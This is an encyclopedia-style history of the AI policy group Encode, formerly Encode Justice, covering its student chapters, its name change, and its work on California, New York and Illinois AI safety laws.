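# Encode, formerly Encode Justice: its change of name and its strategy

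## Encode Justice as a student network, 2020 to 2023

Encode is a US advocacy group that works on law and policy for artificial intelligence (AI). Its small paid staff drafts bills, lobbies legislators, builds coalitions and intervenes in legal disputes. Much of this work concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of mass harm from AI, for example through bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. On its home page, Encode lists among its results a federal provision requiring human action by the President for any nuclear launch.

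Sneha Revanur, a high school student in San Jose, California, founded Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15. For about four years it was a network of unpaid high school and college students, and it first worked on racial bias and surveillance. In late 2024 it began calling itself Encode, and it has since given up volunteer organising for professional policy work.

### The campaign against Proposition 25

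Revanur traces the group to a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. She told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an interview that appears on Encode Justice's *In the News* page, that the software was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending by a Black defendant as by a white defendant. She said she had thought of algorithms as objective until then.

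In 2020 Californians voted on similar tools. The state legislature had passed Senate Bill 10 in 2018 to abolish cash bail, the money people put up to get out of jail while awaiting trial. The bail industry forced a referendum, Proposition 25, which put the law on hold until the vote. A "yes" vote would bring the law into effect and a "no" vote would reject it.

*Proposition 25* (2020), the California Legislative Analyst's Office's official voter guide, explains what would have replaced bail. Jails would have released most people accused of misdemeanours within 12 hours, without assessment. Nearly everyone else would have received a risk score. The scoring tools add up points for traits that research links to new crimes or missed court dates. One tool, for instance, gives more points to people under 22, and repeated failures to appear in court also raise the total. Staff would generally have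 had to release people with low scores. Each court would have made its own rules for medium scores, and people with high scores would have stayed in jail at least until their first hearing.

None of this requires AI in the current sense of the word. Metz noted in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, a CNN report of September 2021, that the risk-assessment software used in the United States was not known to use AI. Most California courts and counties already had these tools. The law would have made them mandatory across the state, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out in *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020).

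The measure divided people who usually vote the same way. Governor Gavin Newsom and the California Democratic Party supported it because it would end a system that ties release to money, and the Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to reduce the number of people in jail. Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed it. Critics argued that data such as arrest history would carry past inequalities in policing into the scores. Bail agents, who stood to lose their business, also opposed the measure. Revanur, too, called cash bail unjust, although a "no" vote would keep it in place.

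According to Metz, Revanur worked with 15 other teenagers, most of whom she knew through school. In other interviews she has put the original group at 10 friends and classmates, or at 20 or 30 students. They held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and called and texted voters. Some helped remotely, including Mrudula Rapaka, a high school student in Virginia who saw Revanur's posts on Instagram and volunteered to phone Californians. Rapaka later helped direct the group's advocacy.

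On 3 November 2020, voters rejected Proposition 25 by 56.4% to 43.6%, a margin of more than two million votes. A few dozen teenagers are unlikely to have decided the result, and Encode Justice has only ever claimed to have helped. But the campaign left Revanur with volunteers who wanted to continue, and they moved on to facial recognition, school surveillance and other uses of algorithms.

### How the chapters worked

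Encode Justice grew through social media and a merger with Data4Humanity, a smaller student group. By June 2021 it had more than a dozen chapters in the United States. Each chapter was a self-run group of student volunteers for a state, country or campus. The Encode Justice website described the chapters as "autonomous" and invited supporters to start or join one. After the name change, Encode's *Our Chapters* page still encouraged people to start a chapter if they could not find their state or country on the map.

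Students also ran the central organisation. In September 2021 its executive team had 15 members, 12 of them still in high school. Kashyap Rajesh, one of the leaders, joined after facial recognition software at school made a false match. Rajesh led the Illinois chapter and then directed more than 40 chapters worldwide. In an interview for Boston University's *Kashyap*, Rajesh described meeting the Korean chapter one morning and the Egyptian chapter the next, using Zoom and Slack. The central organisation sometimes organised joint work, and in 2021 it paired chapters to hold town halls and run email and phone campaigns.

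The North Carolina chapter shows what this looked like locally. Its leader, Siri M, told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that most members lived around Research Triangle Park but that any student in the state could apply through an online form. The chapter ran a workshop on AI in policing, collected students' accounts of surveillance at school, and wrote a memo on state technology policy for legislators and the press. After winning support from local groups, it also lobbied Cary's city council to adopt an ACLU model bill on police surveillance. Siri M did not say that the council had passed it. The North Carolina, Oregon and Georgia chapters each joined EFF's alliance of local organisations in their own right, so "autonomous" seems a fair description.

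Chapters could also take up different subjects. The French chapter sent the European Commission recommendations on the G7's Hiroshima process, an international effort to agree on rules for AI, and asked for environmental protection and ethical oversight.

Alongside the chapters' own projects, the national group ran weekend phone banks and sent members to lobby congressional offices in Washington. Student presenters emailed high school teachers and offered to talk to their classes about facial recognition or social media algorithms. They had reached about 3,000 students by 2021 and more than 20,000 by mid-2024, according to Encode Justice. In September 2021 members joined the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement in a week of action for a state ban on facial recognition in schools.

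The group also says it contributed to local ordinances restricting surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. In Minneapolis, members spoke at a public hearing before the city banned its police and other departments from using facial recognition, though it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

The students' contribution at the White House is better documented. The Office of Science and Technology Policy consulted Encode Justice while drafting its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles published in 2022. Alondra Nelson, who led that work, told the *Washington Post* that the students brought the issues "to life" by describing cameras in their school hallways and the anxiety constant surveillance caused them. In July 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris invited Revanur to a roundtable on AI.

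Reports of the group's size rose steadily:

- In September 2021, Metz reported about 250 volunteers in more than 35 states and 25 countries.
- In May 2023, The Williams Record, the student newspaper at Revanur's college, gave 600 students from 40 countries.
- By that summer the figure was 700, in a speaker profile, SXSW's *Sneha Revanur*, and in September *TIME* magazine gave 800.
- By mid-2024, Encode Justice claimed 1,000 students in over 40 states and 30 countries, with 50 or more chapters.

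All of these are the group's own counts, and they are not fully consistent. In the same month that the student newspaper reported members in 40 countries, Politico reported 600 members in 30. It is also unclear how much a student had to do to count as a member. If other chapters enrolled people through a form, as North Carolina did, the totals may reflect sign-ups more than active volunteers.

### Justice, safety and the quarrel over AI risk

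Revanur chose the name Encode Justice, and told the *Bulletin* that she had wanted to avoid a negative view of technology. The name referred to building justice into AI systems from the beginning. On its website, Encode Justice called this "more than just a name" and said its mission was to "encode, not end code". By 2024 it had changed the passage to refer to encoding "justice and safety". The added word mattered because many people working on justice in AI and many working on AI safety distrusted each other.

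The first group deals with harms that have already happened, such as biased scores in court or wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match. It can point to documented victims, and it tends to ask for audits, bans and ways to appeal. The second group worries about what more capable systems could do, including helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control. Its case depends partly on extrapolation, and it tends to ask for tests and limits on the most advanced models.

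The disagreement became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter gained over 30,000 signatures and angered many people in AI policy. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the result as a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between the two groups.

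The conflict is partly about which harms get attention. A year later, a coalition that included the ACLU, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute wrote to the US government's standards agency about its new AI Safety Institute. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) sets out the coalition's view that work on theoretical risks has to begin with the ways AI is hurting people now. The signatories feared that newer worries would overshadow well-known harms.

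Encode Justice started on this side of the argument. It had campaigned with ACLU affiliates in two states and planned a project with the Algorithmic Justice League, which researches and publicises AI bias. Revanur's view of the technology later changed. In May 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that in 2020 she had expected society to hand more decisions to AI. She had thought the main danger was that AI "wouldn't be good enough" and that people would defer to biased or unreliable systems for the sake of efficiency. She now fears that society underestimates what AI will be able to do.

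Friends had tried and failed to persuade her of this. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at college, and using such systems every day convinced her that she had been wrong to dismiss the idea. Her account at the time was slightly different. In May 2023 she told Politico that the "aha moment" had been a *New York Times* article that February about a seductive and manipulative chatbot. The two accounts are compatible, and in both she was reacting to a working product. They suggest that people disagree about AI risk partly because they disagree about capabilities, since someone who expects AI to remain unreliable will worry most about people trusting it too much.

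The Politico interview accompanied an open letter in which Encode Justice and nine other youth organisations asked for young people to be included on AI oversight boards. Revanur said the group had been "somewhat skeptical" about the risks of generative AI, and that the letter marked a pivot.

On 25 October 2023 Encode Justice went further and published a joint letter to congressional leaders with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause proposal. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) rejected the "false choice" between documented harms and potentially catastrophic threats. It described regulation as "not zero-sum" and proposed a federal licensing system to deal with both. Independent evaluators would check for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. A developer could release an advanced system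 only after showing that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the two aims need different laws. It is less convincing as an answer to concerns about limited attention, since legislators and small advocacy groups can only press so many demands at once. Even under the proposed licences, the most capable models would have faced the strictest scrutiny.

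### AI 2030

In its last large campaign under the old name, Encode Justice tried to keep both sets of concerns together. *AI 2030* set out 22 demands for governments and companies to meet by the end of the decade. Encode Justice launched the platform on 16 May 2024, days before an international AI summit in Seoul. Revanur, Gandhi and their three co-authors were all 22 or younger.

Nine of the demands come under trust and human connection, including labels on AI-generated content and a right to opt out of embedded chatbots. Four concern fundamental rights, including a demand for independent audits of systems that affect those rights. Three concern jobs and the economy, and two deal with autonomous weapons. The last four cover international cooperation, including a global authority to set safety standards and national rules that would make negligent developers liable. The first three groups,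 which contain 16 of the 22 demands, have headings that Encode Justice could have used before ChatGPT, though the platform also warns of biological weapons and rogue systems.

The signatories also came from both sides. They included Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, and Maya Wiley, who heads a large civil rights coalition, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who have warned of catastrophic risk. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until that month, told the *South China Morning Post* that the platform's combination of inclusivity and safety had attracted her (*Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*).

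Revanur told Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, that the platform was also "a to-do list for us", to pursue with state, federal and international lawmakers. She expected the global authority to take years and meet plenty of resistance. Adam Billen, a co-author and the group's policy director, thought watermarks on AI output and rules for AI in political advertising were closer to happening.

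## The new name and the move to a paid policy staff, 2024 to 2026

### Dating the change

In the interview about AI 2030, Quach introduced Revanur as the founder of Encode Justice and then wrote of "Encode's ambitious AI 2030 agenda". In June 2024 "Encode" was only an abbreviation, and the group kept its full name through the summer.

In late September Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill co-sponsored by Encode Justice on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. Sunny Gandhi, identified as vice president of political affairs "at Encode Justice", responded in a statement on the California State Senate website. The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), published on 20 October, still called Revanur president of Encode Justice.

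Four days later, on 24 October 2024, the group put out a press release under the name Encode. It concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who had died by suicide, and his mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The release seems to be the earliest dated document in which the group itself used the new name. A comment article in The Guardian, written soon after the veto, also mentions "the youth tech advocacy group Encode", but journalists had been shortening the name for months.

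The old name continued to appear after the change. Encode's *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2024), released on 4 December, uses "Encode" in the main text, but its standard closing paragraph begins "About Encode Justice" and switches between the two names. In January 2025 the group uploaded a report with "Encode-Justice" in the file name. These leftovers suggest that nobody updated earlier documents, so the October release is better evidence of when the name changed.

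### How Encode described itself

On its old home page, Encode Justice called itself the world's first and largest youth movement "for safe, equitable AI". In the October release, Encode kept most of that sentence but replaced "equitable" with "responsible" and raised the membership figure from 1,000 to 1,300 young people. Encode therefore dropped "equitable" from its standard description at about the same time as it dropped "Justice" from its name, though in a 2025 volunteer recruitment sheet it still wanted AI systems to be "safe, equitable, and accountable".

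In December 2024 Encode described itself in three ways within four weeks. In the petition release it still called itself a youth movement. Later that week over 30 organisations, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another AI policy group, sent House leaders a letter about deepfakes. In announcing the letter, Encode called itself "a youth-led organization", which implies young leaders but not a mass membership.

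The third description came with the annual defence act, which included a provision on AI and nuclear weapons. The act became law on 23 December, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a release apparently written for that day, describes the group as "a leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" that worked "extensively with defense and intelligence community stakeholders". It does not mention young people, but Encode's release of 29 December 2024, about a legal brief against OpenAI's restructuring, uses "youth-led" again. Encode evidently chose its description to suit the audience.

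Encode's home page changed too. After the veto, it described Encode as "mobilizing policymakers and the public to ensure AI benefits society", and its examples included workshops for young people in Chicago and testimony on facial recognition. In early 2025 it described Encode as "advancing safeguards to strengthen American leadership in artificial intelligence", and the first example was a Capitol Hill event with the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrats Dick Durbin and Amy Klobuchar. This later version mentions the OpenAI brief of December 2024. It treats the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on deepfake pornography, as a bill still needing support, so it dates from before President Trump signed the act in May 2025.

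By August 2026 Encode described itself as "a small advocacy team" fighting "to make AI work for the American people". The description no longer included the words "youth" or "movement".

### Why "Justice" went

Encode does not appear to have explained in public why it dropped the word, so any explanation is an inference from dates and wording.

One guess is that the group wanted a name that would suit a Republican Washington, where "justice" might mark it as left-wing. The new name cannot have been a reaction to Donald Trump's election victory on 5 November 2024, which came twelve days after the Setzer release. It could have been a precaution, since the election was close and bills on deepfakes needed Republican votes whoever won, but no document shows that anyone at Encode thought this way.

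The language of security and American leadership, by contrast, first appears about seven weeks after the election. The subject is probably part of the explanation, since a group announcing a provision in a defence act has an obvious reason to mention national security. But "American leadership" also stood above work on chatbots and deepfakes on the home page, and it is reasonable to see this as an adjustment to the new administration. The adjustment was limited, since on the same page Encode showed a photograph from Revanur's meeting with Kamala Harris and took credit for contributing to President Biden's executive order on AI.

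A shift in the group's work better explains why the name changed in October. By then its biggest campaign had been SB 1047, while "Encode Justice" suggested its early work on bias and surveillance. Convenience may also have mattered, since people already said "Encode". Neither explanation means the group had abandoned its older concerns, and its first release under the new name was about harm that a chatbot had allegedly done to a child.

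### Section 1638

The nuclear provision illustrates how Encode now worked. In 2020 the students had telephoned voters about a ballot measure, but this time a few people tried to get a paragraph into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy bill. Encode says it worked with the offices of the Armed Services Committees in both chambers and "helped develop key aspects" of Section 1638. It also says it led a coalition of former defence officials, former National Security Council staff, arms control experts and AI safety researchers. Its allies in Congress were Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, though the act passed with votes from both parties.

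Section 1638 has two parts, both in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The first is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force. Congress states that AI could help secure strategic communications and early warning networks, improve planning, and model how stockpiled weapons work. It adds that "particular care" is needed to avoid making the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

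The second part is a statement of policy. It declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it names three ways in which this could happen:

- through the functioning of weapons systems
- through the validation of communications from command authorities
- through the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions"

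The statute is weaker than Encode's summary of it. On its 2026 home page, Encode says that AI "must never" compromise nuclear safeguards and that a launch "must always" require human action by the President. The statute uses "should not", and it treats the human-action requirement as an existing principle that AI ought to leave intact. The section does not ban particular systems, require reporting or set a penalty. The Center for AI Policy, another AI safety group, also read the section generously. Its *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes the section as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a phrase that is not in the text.

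Encode also called the measure the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command and control. "First statute" would be safer, because Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to a position that President Biden already shared with China. Encode had helped write an existing commitment into law, which was a modest but real gain because a later president cannot simply withdraw it.

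It is harder to judge how much of the gain belongs to Encode, since the detailed account of its role comes from Encode itself. But the method suited a small group, because committee staff can add a paragraph to a defence bill without a public campaign, and the bill passes every year. Encode later used the same approach for research funding. It says it secured language in the report accompanying the Senate's defence spending bill for 2026, directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritise work on AI reliability, interpretability (how models work internally) and hardware security.

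### Revanur's case against volunteer organising

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur gave two reasons for leaving the volunteer model. The first was that building networks of volunteers took too much work for what it achieved. Encode Justice could get students to act in a particular state, or persuade a lot of people to call their member of Congress, but she found it "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes".

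Her second reason was that people's opinions on AI vary widely and are often half-formed, so she thought it almost impossible for anyone to claim to be "the voice of the people". She did not want to exaggerate support that might not exist. Encode now brings together groups that already have firm views on an issue, such as child-safety organisations and parents who blame AI companions for a child's death, and lets them speak for themselves. Revanur considers this more honest and more effective.

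The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, had expected the opposite strategy. The public was now very angry about AI and saw the technology industry as out of control. Qureshi suggested that a grassroots organisation might be better placed to use this anger than a professional group with access to legislators.

Revanur's first reason fits Encode Justice's record. Its members had helped in several local campaigns, but it was never clear that they had changed the result. Negotiating a bill also takes months of attention, which students with classes can rarely give. But this experience comes from years when few voters cared about AI, so it is weaker evidence of what volunteers could do in 2026, particularly if they were adults who could vote and whose jobs were at stake.

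The second reason is a good argument against claiming to represent everyone, but not against having members, because a membership group can speak for its members and say how many it has. Coalitions have a similar problem. Bereaved parents speak for themselves, but Encode helps decide which groups to bring together, and a legislator who meets them still learns little about what most people think.

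Encode also did not give up mass tactics at once. Its December 2024 petition with ARI aimed to collect thousands of signatures within a week, though a petition needs a website and publicity rather than chapters.

### What became of the chapters

Encode kept its chapters for at least a year after dropping its old name. Its 2025 recruitment sheet listed three kinds of volunteer role. Some volunteers would contribute to consultations by international bodies and build a global campaign around AI 2030. "Organizers" would run activities in a country or city, produce at least one policy report or memo, and hold a minimum number of workshops. "Supporters" would only be local contacts who shared information and feedback. The sheet also listed past activities, including testimony at United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons and a conference in Nigeria.

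In November 2025 Encode's website still had a chapters page, with the local groups renamed Encode California, Encode France and Encode New York. The page reported 1,300 members, the same figure as in October 2024. Earlier counts had risen every few months, so the network had probably stopped growing, or the staff were no longer counting members.

The clearest break came in 2026. In March Encode listed nine staff and directors, three of them university students. One was Revanur, in her final year at Stanford. Kashyap Rajesh, who had built up the chapter programme, was director of public education, and Adrian Klaits, a second-year student at the University of Virginia, was director of international affairs. By July neither Rajesh nor Klaits was on the staff page. The August home page has a contact form for people who want to help but lists no chapters. By late May Revanur was already speaking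 of the volunteers in the past tense, so the central organisation seems to have dropped the programme that spring, if not earlier, though it does not appear to have announced a closure.

Local outcomes varied, and Encode Canada kept going with its own leaders. In *The Future of AI*, Wardrop and Li (2025) described a programme of political advocacy, community organising, education and online content before that year's Canadian election. Aimee Li co-directed Encode Canada while studying at McGill University in Montreal, according to *Aimee Li*, a conference speaker page from MUTEK Forum. In January 2026 another McGill student published *Your wrist, your data, their access* (O'Neil, 2026), a column on wearable devices and privacy, under the Encode Canada name.

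There is less evidence about the American chapters. In November 2025 EFF's Electronic Frontier Alliance still listed the Oregon and Georgia chapters under the old name, in the entries *Encode Justice OR* and *Encode Justice GA*. Both entries link to Instagram accounts whose names use only "encode" and the state's initials. A directory entry can stay online long after a group stops meeting, so it is unclear whether either chapter was still active.

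### The paid staff

In October 2025 Encode had three full-time employees, Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Revanur was not one of them because she was still at college. In March 2026 the staff page listed nine people, including Revanur and two other students. In July and August it listed ten, none of them students, and seven of the ten were in Washington. The figures are not quite comparable because the website does not say who works full-time, but the staff had clearly grown a good deal in under a year.

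Revanur remains president and runs the organisation with Gandhi and Adam Billen, who became co-executive directors between October 2025 and March 2026. As vice presidents, the two had shared much of the federal work, including the nuclear provision. Both rose through Encode Justice, where Billen worked while studying data science, political science and Russian at American University. Gandhi has a computer science degree and held technical jobs at NASA, the consultancy Deloitte and a nuclear energy company.

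Later recruits mostly came from government or other policy organisations. Seve Christian, Encode's California director, spent seven years on the state legislature's staff, according to the group's summer 2026 biographies. Christian was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, the AI transparency law that California passed in 2025. Brian McGrail, who joined as senior policy counsel between March and July 2026, had clerked for two federal judges and advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Jesse Rothman, who joined in the same months to manage coalitions, had directed a task force on AI for the Council on Criminal Justice, a subject close to the one Encode began with.

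Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, is the best-known staff member after Revanur. He earned a law degree and a master's in public policy at Stanford and worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. He then worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group concerned with catastrophic risk, where McGrail also worked. He had moved to Encode by February 2025, when it quoted him as its general counsel and vice president of state affairs. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that month, he complained that the summit's tone was "fundamentally out of touch" with the speed of AI progress.

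Encode is small, and Calvin's job there goes well beyond legal advice. He led its state lobbying and its challenge to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI served him with a subpoena at home in August 2025. The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard that hosted him in April 2026, called him "a central figure" behind SB 53. His title in *Nathan Calvin*, Encode's August 2026 biography of him, is general counsel and no longer includes state affairs.

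He also reads the bills that Encode's allies want it to support. Child-safety groups often propose limits on what chatbots may say to minors or what minors may see online, which can conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Calvin checks every one of these bills for that conflict, and that Encode values child safety and free speech equally. She did not name a bill that Encode had refused to support as a result, so it is hard to tell how often the check changes a decision.

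Encode does not think free speech should settle every case. In April 2025 it joined other groups in filing a brief in the Setzer lawsuit on whether the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Billen warned against treating the amendment as "a complete protection against liability". The groups asked the court to find out how the technology worked before deciding. Under their position, a company could still win on free-speech grounds once the facts were known, which is compatible with Calvin's caution about new laws. The brief also shows Encode's old and new identities overlapping, since it called for legal skills but Encode signed it as a youth advocacy organisation, six months after dropping "Justice" from its name.

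## Coalitions and state laws, 2024 to 2026

Encode's best-known results since it changed its name are state laws on the most capable AI models. Revanur described the method behind these laws to 80,000 Hours in May 2026. Encode and its allies choose a practice that a few developers of these models already follow voluntarily, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and ask a state to require it of the whole industry. Companies that already comply have less reason to fight the bill.

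Once one governor signs such a law and gets credit for it, legislators in other states can more easily copy it and can add to it. Supporters of the state laws then have leverage in Congress, because they can refuse to support any weaker federal law.

Revanur considers the safety plans a lesser gain because many companies were already writing them. She cares more about building state offices that could act quickly if Congress does not. After the California and New York laws passed, Encode therefore turned to whether the offices enforcing them would have enough money and expertise.

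### Co-sponsorship in California

California gives outside groups an unusually formal role in lawmaking. A legislator writes and carries the bill, but organisations can co-sponsor it, and co-sponsors help negotiate the text, recruit supporters and testify beside the legislator. At an Assembly hearing on SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener introduced Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action as two of the bill's sponsors, according to a CalMatters transcript.

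Revanur says Encode was present for many of the negotiations on both of Wiener's AI safety bills, though she attributes many of the decisions to Wiener. Official analyses of California bills list the co-sponsors, so a group's involvement is easier to check there than in most states.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047 with Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to Wiener's release on the California State Senate website. The bill would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required a way to shut models down, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Revanur says Encode Justice brought in labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated their letters of support.

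In his September 2024 veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California Legislature, Governor Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* recounts that he also feared a law covering only the most advanced models could give people "a false sense of security". Newsom then convened a group of researchers to recommend an approach.

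Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, and the Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May. The researchers published their final report in June, and Revanur says its recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of the bill. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments based on the report, and Encode (2025) welcomed the amendments as a "trust-but-verify" approach.

Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers of frontier models must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The law also protects employees who report certain risks, and it sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

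The co-sponsors made substantial concessions to get SB 53 passed. On 20 August the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) still described the bill as imposing auditing requirements, but the final law has none. Revanur said the co-sponsors had to give up third-party audits in negotiations, though she considered them central to the original bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm.

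Revanur's favourite part of the final text is its coverage of internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, often before the public can use them. She says companies wanted to remove it and that it survived mainly because Encode negotiated hard. But the late amendments exempted risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

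Good evidence supports Encode's general claim that it sponsored SB 53 and helped pass it. The California Legislature's Senate floor analysis (2025) lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, as the bill's sources, or sponsors. Economic Security California Action's release *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) also lists Encode among the leaders of the campaign.

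KQED's independent report, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, calls Encode one of the "primary drivers" of a coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups that wrote to Newsom in favour of the bill. The headline suggests that KQED was not simply repeating the sponsors' view of the law. None of these accounts establishes who saved the provision on internal deployment, and the main evidence on that point is Revanur's own description.

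### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act by July 2025, when SB 53 was still in the California Assembly, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The RAISE Act then waited months for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Because of this overlap, New York does not fit neatly into a sequence in which each state improves on the last.

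*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the New York bill originally required audits, but that this requirement disappeared during negotiations heavily influenced by industry. New York had aligned the bill with California's law by the time Hochul signed it in late 2025, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's law may have limited how far New York went, at least on audits.

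The final act requires frontier AI companies to be transparent about their safety measures and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. However, it has no whistleblower provisions, as the comparison in law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows.

Encode says it "helped pass" the RAISE Act, which is plausible but hard to check. Revanur credits the leadership of the bill's legislative sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. New York lacks California's system of co-sponsorship, so no comparable official statement shows what Encode contributed.

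### Audits in Illinois

Illinois restored the requirement that California and New York had dropped. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how this works:

- The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result.
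- The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Developers must also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

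The audit checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, acknowledged that a company could do everything it had promised and its model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

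Industry groups opposed even this. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without established national standards. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

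Encode's role in Illinois is less clear than its role in California. Encode says on its home page that it helped pass SB 315 and that its representatives appeared beside Pritzker at the signing. Dougherty names Secure AI as one of the groups that helped shape the bill, and Schweikert lists Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state emergency agency among those whose concerns led to amendments, but neither mentions Encode. *Edly-Allen's Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks*, the signing release from the bill's Senate sponsor, published by Illinois Senate Democrats, has statements from Anthropic and the Transparency Coalition but none from Encode. Encode may well have lobbied for the bill, but Secure AI appears from the public evidence to have been the more prominent advocate.

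### Partners on deepfakes

Encode chooses different allies for different tasks. It has drafted and negotiated rules for frontier models with AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project. The Future of Life Institute, its partner in the 2023 licensing proposal, later signed a letter to the Senate with it. Its closest partner in Washington has been Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), first on deepfakes and then on federal preemption, the use of federal rules to block or override state laws.

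The deepfake campaign of December 2024 supported two bills that had already passed the Senate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and required online platforms to remove them on request. The DEFIANCE Act would have let victims sue the people responsible.

It was easier to build a coalition around these causes than around catastrophic risk. The one Encode assembled with ARI included the victim support organisation RAINN, the progressive group Public Citizen, the conservative American Principles Project and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. It even included a trade body, the Software and Information Industry Association.

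Encode and ARI wanted the House to pass both bills before the end of 2024. The House did not, and Congress had to start again in January 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law that May. Encode's claim to have "helped pass" it is reasonable, but senators from both parties had written the bill and won Senate approval before this joint push began. Encode may have gained a more lasting benefit from practice in working with conservatives and child-safety groups, whose help it soon needed.

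### The fight over federal preemption

In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have blocked the state laws that Encode's strategy depended on. The Senate struck the moratorium from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1. The coalition against it included parents who feared losing protections for children, social conservatives who distrusted what the technology was doing to families, and musicians and actors who wanted to prevent companies from cloning their voices.

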